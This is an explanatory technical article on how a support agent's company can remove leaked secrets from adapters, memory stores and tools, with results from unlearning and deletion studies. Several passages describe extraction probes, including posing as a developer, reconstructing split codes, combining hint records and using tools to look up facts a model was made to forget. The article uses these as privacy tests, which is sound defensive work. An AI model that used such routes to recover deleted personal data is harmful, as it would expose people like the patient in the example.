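The company has to decide how to divide the logs among adapters before it knows where a secret will turn up. In this table, a client is a business with many users.

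| One adapter for each | What deletion removes | What the agent can't share |
|---|---|---|
| User | Everything it learned from that user | Anything it learned from one user |
| Client | Everything it learned from that client's staff | A fix that would help other clients |
| Week | Everything it learned from anyone that week | Nothing, if it uses all the weeks together |

Dividing adapters by user or client also protects secrets before anyone notices them. If the system attaches only the adapter for the person asking, a stranger can't get Maria's diagnosis from an adapter trained on her tickets. With weekly adapters, every customer could have spent a month trying to extract it. But dividing by person works only if each secret appears in only one person's data. If a colleague also wrote about Maria's illness, the colleague's adapter may contain it too.

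How much the agent loses by not sharing one adapter across users depends on the data. Kuo and colleagues trained models to predict which of 20 Reddit forums a comment came from. With 2,500 users, separate adapters were right 86% of the time, and one adapter trained on everyone's comments was right 74%. People post similar generic comments in different forums, so the shared adapter was learning from conflicting examples. On Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, the topic depends more on the words of the post than on who wrote it. Training on everyone's posts together beat the personalised method they tested there.

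Support tickets are probably more like Stack Overflow, because a fix that works for one customer usually works for another. An agent with only per-user adapters would have to learn each fix again for every user, and would have none of those fixes when a new customer wrote in. Storage is a smaller problem. Adapters for 10,000 users would take up 340 gigabytes, and a year of weekly adapters would take up less than 2 gigabytes.

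### Using many adapters at once

Weekly adapters let the agent share what it learns only if it can use many of them together. Adding up their corrections, the obvious way to combine them, can work badly because each adapter learns as if it were the only change to the model, so their effects can interfere. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for four specialist subjects and found that attaching all four made the model worse at every subject. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and averaged the changes, the merged model knew no more about the authors than it had before training.

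Kuo and colleagues' own method, SIFT-Masks, reduces this interference by giving each user only part of the merged change. Before training, the developer assigns every weight a random sign, plus or minus. A user's training may move a weight only in the direction of its sign. The developer then merges all the users' changes into one set, T, and keeps a mask for each user, which records in one bit per weight whether that user's training moved it. When user c asks a question, the system uses the weights

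W + m_c ⊙ T,

where the mask m_c is 1 for weights that the user's training moved and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry.

To delete a user, the developer repeats that user's training, subtracts the resulting change from T, and discards the mask. The other masks do not change because each depends only on its own user's data and on signs that the developer drew before seeing any data. Deleting 500 users one after another takes about 500 short training runs, while retraining a shared model after each deletion would take the equivalent of about 125,000, or 250 times as much work. The table gives the results for 2,500 Reddit users.

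| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each user | 86% | 95 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3 GB |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 74% | 38 MB |
| Plain merging | 59% | 38 MB |

Repeating the user's training is awkward because it has to produce exactly the same numbers as before, which requires the same software and hardware. It also needs the data that the user wants deleted, so the company would have to keep Maria's ticket to make the agent forget it later. Keeping separate adapters avoids both problems, and 95 gigabytes is not much storage for a company that runs its own language model.

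### Experts that their owners can withdraw

Larger removable parts can work together better if each is trained alongside the same frozen model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Each data owner trains one new expert beside the frozen public expert in their own copy of a public 7-billion-parameter model. The router has a separate list of numbers for each expert, so an owner can withdraw an expert by deleting it and its list.

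The model with seven added experts had 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. Shi and colleagues put the gain over the public model at 41%, although these averages imply 24%. Removing the expert trained on news lowered the score for writing news articles and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

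Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees the complete removal of its data, but one optional step seems to weaken this guarantee. After combining the experts, a developer can tune the router on public texts chosen because they resemble each owner's private data. If an owner later withdraws, the tuned lists for the remaining experts may still depend slightly on that owner's data. Skipping this step lowered the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, so a developer who wants exact deletion can skip it with little loss in performance.

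While an expert is attached, people may be able to extract its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and ten attempts to continue each one. It closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents with the maths expert attached, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never seen them. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the weights.

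Each expert has about 4 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens, as much text as the support agent would see in 1,000 nights. This design would suit data from a hospital or a publisher better than data from a single customer or a week of tickets.

### Training each part on top of the last

Another way to make adapters work together is to train each one with the earlier ones attached. Each new adapter learns to build on the earlier ones but also depends on them, so deleting an adapter means also deleting every adapter trained after it.

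Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, reduce this loss by training in several orders. Their method, S3T, divides the data into slices and assigns each slice its own adapter layers:

1. The developer trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1.
2. The developer freezes that adapter and trains the one in the layer below on slices 1 and 2.
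3. The developer continues down the model, adding a slice each time.

If someone asks to delete a record in slice 3 of 4, the developer switches off the adapters for slices 3 and 4, and the model keeps working with the first two. A deletion from slice 1 would leave no working adapters, so the developer also trains copies with the slices in the orders 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the copy that began with slice 2 still has three working adapters. After a further deletion from slice 2, the copy that began with slice 3 still has two. The system needs retraining only when no copy has any working adapters left.

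Training this way did little harm to the model's performance. After instruction tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.6% on a broad exam with S3T and 59.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. In one comparison, S3T with eight orders handled 1.6 times as many deletions before it had to retrain from scratch as SISA, the earlier method of sharding and slicing the data. On a set of small photographs, 1,000 deletions took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with full retraining. However, S3T requires more training beforehand, since every order needs its own run.

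### Reserving weights for a topic

All of these methods divide the data by source or time. A developer can also divide it by topic with gradient routing, a technique that controls which weights each piece of text can change.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which weights each text can change during training. Ordinarily, the error on a text produces a gradient that can change every weight in the model. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by a mask chosen according to the text. Where the mask is 0, the text can't change the weights, though the model still uses them to make its prediction. In one experiment, the researchers added extra units to a small model and routed the gradients from stories about forests to those units during training. Deleting the units then removed much of what the model had learned from the stories.

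The technique also worked when Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories. They suggest that a few labelled stories make the reserved units useful for predicting text about forests, and that the model then uses those units for unlabelled forest stories too. This would reduce the errors on those stories, so training on them would change the rest of the model less. They call this absorption. With some labels missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, because a filter lets every unlabelled forest story into training. However, gradient routing also made the model worse on other stories.

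In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and called it selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a few units and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The model trained on some of the other articles without using those weights, so that it would still work after they were deleted.

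After deleting the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues trained the model on biology again and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained normally on everything:

| How they removed biology | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| SGTM | 350 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |

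SGTM did about as well as the two filtered models, which serve as controls, and RMU did far worse. Training with SGTM took about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. The models were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

In 2026 Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several topics. Their method, GRAM, adds a removable module to every layer for each topic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Switching each one on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data. It was also about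 as resistant as filtering when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with about half a million tokens of training, but Shilov and colleagues used far more, 92 million, in their test of SGTM. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

GRAM doesn't provide exact deletion. Anthropic describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while a module learns, but in the test with these four topics, Roland and colleagues let about half of the batches of specialist text change the general weights too. This helped the model learn the topics, but some of what it learned may remain after the module is deleted. Deleting ordinary LoRA adapters from a base model that had never seen the specialist text removed the topics about as well. GRAM's advantages were that its modules worked well together and that it performed better when half of the data had no labels.

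### Why reserved weights miss unforeseen secrets

The developer has to choose the topics before training starts. Virology suits this because people can recognise it in advance and there is a lot of text about it. Each of GRAM's four topics had about 40 million tokens. Nobody at the support company knew on day 10 that Maria's diagnosis would need a module, and a single ticket has far too little text to train a module.

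The company could instead reserve modules for kinds of secret, such as health, passwords and corporate deals. A classifier would label each ticket, and on day 40 the company would delete the health module, losing everything in it. A ticket that the classifier had missed might also have changed the shared weights. Absorption would reduce this leakage somewhat. In one of Shilov and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but its shared weights learned only as much as a normal model would from about 1 million. That much leakage is acceptable for a language, but an API key could leak into the shared weights from a single ticket. If a program can recognise a key well enough to route it to a module, the company should delete the key from the log before training.

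Shilov and colleagues also cite a method from Ghosal and colleagues that tries to confine the memorization of individual examples, which would be closer to what the company needs. Dividing the tickets by date is simpler, because each one has a date and nobody has to recognise the secret first.

### The support agent with weekly adapters

Suppose the company had frozen the 8-billion-parameter model from the start and trained a new adapter each week, updating it every night on that day's logs. The week 2 adapter, which covers days 8 to 14, would have learned the key, the diagnosis and the merger on day 10. By day 40 the company would have had six adapters, the last one unfinished.

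If the company trained each adapter separately on the frozen model, it can delete week 2 in seconds and keep the other five, losing seven of the forty days of learning. The week 3 adapter still contains the price change from day 20. Later adapters probably also contain the refund policy that began on day 9, because customers kept asking about it and each adapter had to learn it afresh. But if a rare printer fault came up only on day 13, the fix is lost.

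The company can recover most of this by removing the tickets that contain the secrets and retraining the week 2 adapter on the rest. At the earlier rate of 100 minutes a night, that takes about 12 GPU-hours, and it would take no longer if the company had noticed the secrets a year later. Retraining requires the logs from week 2, so a company that deletes its logs after two weeks can delete the adapter but can't train a replacement.

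If the company had trained each adapter on top of the earlier ones, only week 1 would survive the deletion. Restoring the other 33 days would take about 55 GPU-hours, slightly more than rolling back to the day-9 checkpoint. S3T's approach could avoid most of this loss. If the company had also trained a copy in the order 3-4-5-6-1-2, deleting week 2 would leave that copy with all five other weeks. To have such a copy ready for any week, the company would need copies trained in six orders, each ending with a different week, and it would have to keep retraining them as new weeks arrived.

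Separate adapters therefore make deletion easiest, but the company has to find out whether the agent can use six of them together. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that systems with several adapters can choose the wrong one for a question or run into conflicts when merging them. Before adopting the design, the company could compare it with a single adapter trained on all six weeks. If the separate adapters did much worse, it could switch to monthly ones, which would be easier to combine but would lose more at each deletion. Daily adapters would have limited the loss to day 10, but the agent would have had to combine forty of them.

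Even if the adapters are trained separately, deleting the week 2 adapter may not remove all three secrets. The agent replied with that adapter attached from day 11, so its replies in later logs could have contained a secret that the other adapters then learned. As with a rollback, the company should leave the agent's replies out of training.

The merger is the hardest secret to confine to one week, because the tickets that hint at it may be spread over several. The company should run the multiple-choice test for the merger with each remaining adapter attached alone, then with all of them attached together, using the frozen model as the control. If only one adapter makes the model more likely to choose the true partner, the company can delete and retrain that adapter. If the effect appears only when several are attached, the clues are spread across them, and the company has to remove those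 tickets from every week and retrain each affected adapter.

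## Keeping secrets in a memory store, and deleting every copy

Even a small adapter mixes a week of lessons into millions of numbers, so the company can't delete one ticket's effect without losing or retraining the whole week. The company can avoid this by freezing the weights for good and having the agent write its lessons to a memory store, then retrieve them when similar tickets arrive. Maria's diagnosis would then be a record in a database, and the company could delete it without losing the fix for the rare printer fault. This works only if the agent learns enough from its notes and the company can find every copy of a secret.

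### Learning without training

Tablan and colleagues tested frozen banking agents that could save a short rule after each attempt. The agents had to find the right policies among about 700 documents and then make the correct changes to a customer's account. Each agent started with an empty memory and attempted each of 97 tasks four times.

Corrections after failed attempts raised the success rate of Mistral Large from 6.4% to 17.0%, and of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral did even better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, succeeding 28.9% of the time. An adapter can't be moved between models like this because it works only with its own base model.

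The conditions were favorable because the agents kept meeting the same 97 tasks and always received correct feedback. Tablan and colleagues also didn't train any weights for comparison, so it is unclear how much learning a company gives up by freezing them.

Retrieval has some clear weaknesses. Training can change how a model responds to any input, whereas a stored lesson helps only if the agent searches for it, finds it and follows it. When Mistral solved a task while learning from corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

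An agent can also apply a lesson where it does harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen model that repaired programs over twelve rounds and kept a short instruction in memory. When the agent applied instructions learned from one kind of bug to every other kind, its average score was 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never learned anything. Using each instruction only for the kind of bug it came from raised the score to 0.816. In 27 further runs, sharing instructions across kinds of bugs did about as well as no learning, and keeping them separate scored 0.055 higher.

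The support company could divide its memory by product or by client, as it could divide its adapters. It could also attach permissions to each record, which would give it finer control than an adapter does.

### Summaries that outlive the record

Agents rewrite what they store, which makes it harder to delete a secret from a memory store. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chat histories, then tried to extract them by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, or posing as a developer. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, storing only key facts instead of raw messages cut the recovery rate from 73% to 29%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%.

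Summaries therefore reduce exposure but also create copies. The table shows what the same model could still reveal from a memory of key facts after each of five ways of handling a deletion request.

| Deletion mode | What the operator does | Strings recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves everything in place | 21% |
| Raw record only | Removes the string from the original message | 21% |
| New summaries | Also summarizes the cleaned messages again | 0% |
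| Full purge | Removes the string from messages and summaries | 0% |
| Redaction | Replaces the string with a marker everywhere | 0% |

Deleting only the raw record did not change what the summaries revealed. The figure was as low as 21% only because most summaries had already left the string out.

This test used just 50 cases, so it could have shown zero recoveries even if the true rate were several percent. It also looked only for exact copies of random strings, so it would have missed a summary that turned "asthma" into "breathing trouble". The test didn't cover caches or what someone might recover from the embeddings.

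*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent with a matching one that had never seen the secret. After the researchers deleted the original message, one plain question recovered the secret from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in about two-thirds of cases, and never from the matching agent. This is unsurprising, because the experiment's summaries copied the messages word for word. In a second, more worrying experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of each code in separate records, so a search for the whole code would have found nothing to delete. They also stored a public rule for joining the parts, and three models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes.

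When Saleh and colleagues deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, recovery of the secret fell to zero. They also tried a filter to stop the agent from saving the secret again. It blocked every new copy, but the agent still produced the secret in 68% of fresh sessions because the old summary remained, according to figures that Lin, Wang and Zhang give from the study.

### Harmless records that add up

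A secret such as a diagnosis or a merger can survive deletion even if no remaining record or summary states it, because several of them together may reveal it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 such secrets into simulated conversations that ran for one to three months and averaged 2,893 messages. One message stated each secret, and several ordinary ones hinted at it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. A model could not work out the secret from any single hint, but it could from all of them together at least 96% of the time.

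They measured recovery in two ways. In the first, the agent searched its own memory and answered a multiple-choice question. In the second, they gave the same model every surviving record related to the secret. After they deleted the message that stated the secret, the second method still recovered 85 to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory design and the model.

They then let a language model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that a search had found. Deleting the right five messages would have been enough to remove any one secret, but 39 to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable. In one design that stored every message separately, a Qwen model answered only 7.5% of the questions through its own search, but 41% when it was given the surviving records. Testing only by asking the agent would have missed most of the information that remained.

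The higher figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the model exactly the relevant records. A real attacker would have to find about eight relevant messages among thousands. Still, someone with a copy of the database could run many searches, and so could a later version of the agent with better retrieval.

In that design, the hardest secrets to delete were those that depended on a chain of links between different people or firms, because the hints share few words with the deletion request. The merger is probably one of these secrets. Choosing the same number of deletions from a larger pool of search results helped, so the company should search for the partner's executives, lawyers and offices as well as its name.

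### Tracing descendants and reaching backups

Rebuilding every summary that drew on Maria's ticket requires a record of which summaries those are. Lin, Wang and Zhang tested what happens when half of these records are missing. A deletion missed 37% of the summaries and other items it should have reached when the gaps fell at random, and 79% when the gaps were continuous, as they might be after a logging failure.

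Deleting every descendant can also destroy much useful memory. In another of their tests, this removed all the original records, and the agent could no longer recall any of 24 unrelated facts. An agent whose memory they had built without the secret recalled 22. It is therefore better to rebuild summaries from the surviving records than to just delete them. If each nightly summary also draws on the previous one, every summary since day 10 descends from Maria's ticket. The company then has to rebuild them in order, which it can do only if it still has the other tickets.

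Copies can also remain in backups, in the search index and in the unused space of a database file. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes an encryption scheme for dealing with these copies. Each message has its own key, and the system calculates each summary's key from the keys of everything that went into it. Destroying a message's key makes that message and everything derived from it unreadable, including in copies nobody has found.

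The drawback is how much this erases. If a summary draws on n messages and the company deletes a random 1% of all messages, the chance that the summary becomes unreadable is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a summary is deleted whenever any of its source messages is forgotten, forgetting a random 1% of messages gives a summary with 137 sources about a 75% chance of being deleted. In *Forget the Lineage*, where a typical summary had more than a hundred sources, forgetting 1% of messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories. Writing shorter summaries from fewer messages would reduce the loss.

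In the same experiments, the small model that wrote the memory summaries copied 14 of the 35 planted secrets exactly into a summary and included the topic of 22.

### Weights, memory and tools together

An agent can combine information from its weights, its memory and its tools, so testing each part separately isn't enough. If θ is the weights, M the memory store, D the data its tools can reach, and Y the diagnosis, Deeb and Roger's definition of removal becomes

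I(θ, M, D; Y) = 0

for the whole agent. Each part could pass on its own and the agent could still fail. For example, an encrypted note about Maria in the memory store is unreadable by itself, and a decryption key in another database contains nothing about her health, but an agent that can reach both can read the diagnosis.

Information can also move between the weights and the memory store. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "backflow" in *Agentic Unlearning*. Suppose the company gives a memory store to its day-40 agent, whose weights still contain the diagnosis. The agent might mention asthma while handling one of Maria's tickets and save a note about it. If the company deletes the note, the agent can write it again. The diagnosis can also move from the memory store into the weights if the company trains a model on logs in which the agent has quoted its memory.

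Wang and colleagues clean the memory first and the weights second, so that the second step doesn't train on retrieved copies of the secret. Their method works as follows:

1. It blocks the forgotten records from all searches.
2. It follows a graph of which items came from which records. It deletes items that depend only on forgotten records, and marks outdated ones or updates their links if they also have other sources.
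3. It deletes the records and their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index from time to time.
4. It trains the model to be about as uncertain as an untrained one on the forgotten questions, while training normally on the rest.

An item with several sources may still contain the secret, so the second step is safe only if someone rewrites that item or keeps it out of searches.

The evidence for the combined method is modest. On 100 medical exam questions, accuracy was 89% for the original agent, 86% after cleaning only the memory, 74% after changing only the weights, and 73% after both. The combination did better than changing only the weights on a test of whether the questions had been in the training data, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. But the questions covered public medical facts, which a model can know from many sources. The agent got 92.5% of other test questions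 right. A model that had never seen the 100 questions would presumably do about as well on them, so 73% looks like overcorrection.

If the company starts its next agent from a public model and never trains it on logs, the diagnosis can't pass from the memory store into the weights, so the agent can't restore it from the weights after the company deletes it.

### Looking up what the weights forgot

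An agent can use tools to look up facts it has unlearned. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used NPO to make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model forget facts about famous people. Its score on those facts fell from 57.7 to 44.6, but rose to 68.6 once it could use tools such as web search. The agents generally used tools more often on forgotten topics after unlearning, presumably because they could no longer answer from memory.

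The researchers then trained the agent with rewards in simulated tool environments. The agent earned one point for a safe refusal, lost one if a fact it was meant to forget appeared anywhere in its work, and lost two if the fact appeared in its final answer. This training cut the score with tools to 47.5.

The training is meant for developers who release a model and can't control which tools other people connect to it. It is suppression, because it teaches the agent not to look for or repeat a fact that is still available. The support company controls its own tools, and Maria's diagnosis isn't on the public web, so the company can delete her ticket from the ticket system or remove the agent's permission to read it. Either option is simpler and more reliable than the training.

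### When a higher score isn't a recovered secret

Adding memory and tools can also raise an agent's score on forgotten topics without giving it the forgotten facts. *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, by Lin and colleagues, tested unlearning on TOFU's invented authors and introduced AUBench, a benchmark that adds a memory store and an offline search tool. One of the paper's methods combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about other authors. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, scored by how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

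| What the agent could use | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Weights after unlearning | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| The same weights and memory | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| The same weights and search | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| The same weights, memory and search | 36.9 | 63.0 |

Lin and colleagues interpret the rise from 16.8 to 36.9 as memory restoring the agent's access to forgotten content. But according to a caption in the same paper, neither the memory nor the search data contained any record of the forgotten authors. If so, the agent can't have retrieved the answers from either. The paper isn't entirely consistent, since it also describes search data with records for all 200 authors. Search probably contributed little in any case, because the agent with both memory and search used search on only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors.

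A more ordinary explanation is that retrieved notes about the other authors may have shown the model what a good answer looks like. Unlearning had damaged the model so badly that its score on those authors fell by more than half, and a fluent answer with the wrong facts still shares many words with the right one.

The notes may also have helped the model express facts that were still in its weights. In one example, a Qwen model unlearned with NPO correctly said that a forgotten author's mother was a zoologist when it answered with memory, but left this out when it answered from its weights alone. If the caption is right, the model either retained this fact or guessed it. Testing a model trained without the forgotten authors, using the same memory, would help show which. Lin and colleagues describe such a reference model but don't report its scores.

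### A deletion checklist for the support agent

Suppose the company's next agent uses a frozen public model and a memory store. The three secrets again arrive on day 10, and someone notices on day 40. The company could work through these steps:

1. **Stop the spread.** Ask the key's owner to revoke it. Pause new memory writes, nightly summaries and any training on logs, and block the known records from searches.
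2. **List the copies.** Search tickets, notes, summaries, user profiles, caches and saved runs for the key, including encoded or split versions. For the diagnosis and the merger, follow the links from the original tickets, then search for related people and events in case some links are missing.
3. **Delete and rebuild.** Remove the original text, and rewrite every affected summary from the remaining records. Avoid leaving "Maria has been diagnosed with" followed by a redaction mark, which still reveals that she is ill.
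4. **Clean the storage.** Recompute the embeddings, rebuild the search index and clear the caches. Delete old backups or destroy their encryption keys. If some backups have to stay, keep a list of deleted record numbers and apply it whenever someone restores one.
5. **Check the tools.** Delete the secrets from the ticket system and shared files where possible. Where the company must keep a record, such as in a personnel file, remove the agent's access to it.
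6. **Check for training.** Find out whether anyone has trained a model, an adapter or the search system's embedder on the logs since day 10. Each of these needs its own rollback, deletion or tests.
7. **Test the parts and the whole.** Question the agent with its memory and tools switched on, and search its full replies and tool calls for the secrets. Then give a model the surviving records about Maria and the merger directly. As a control, run the same tests with a memory built without the offending tickets.
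8. **Test again later.** Repeat the tests in fresh sessions after the agent has resumed writing to its memory, and after anyone restores a backup.
9. **Follow up outside the system.** Ask vendors and customers to delete any copies they received, and tell Maria about any that the company can't recover.
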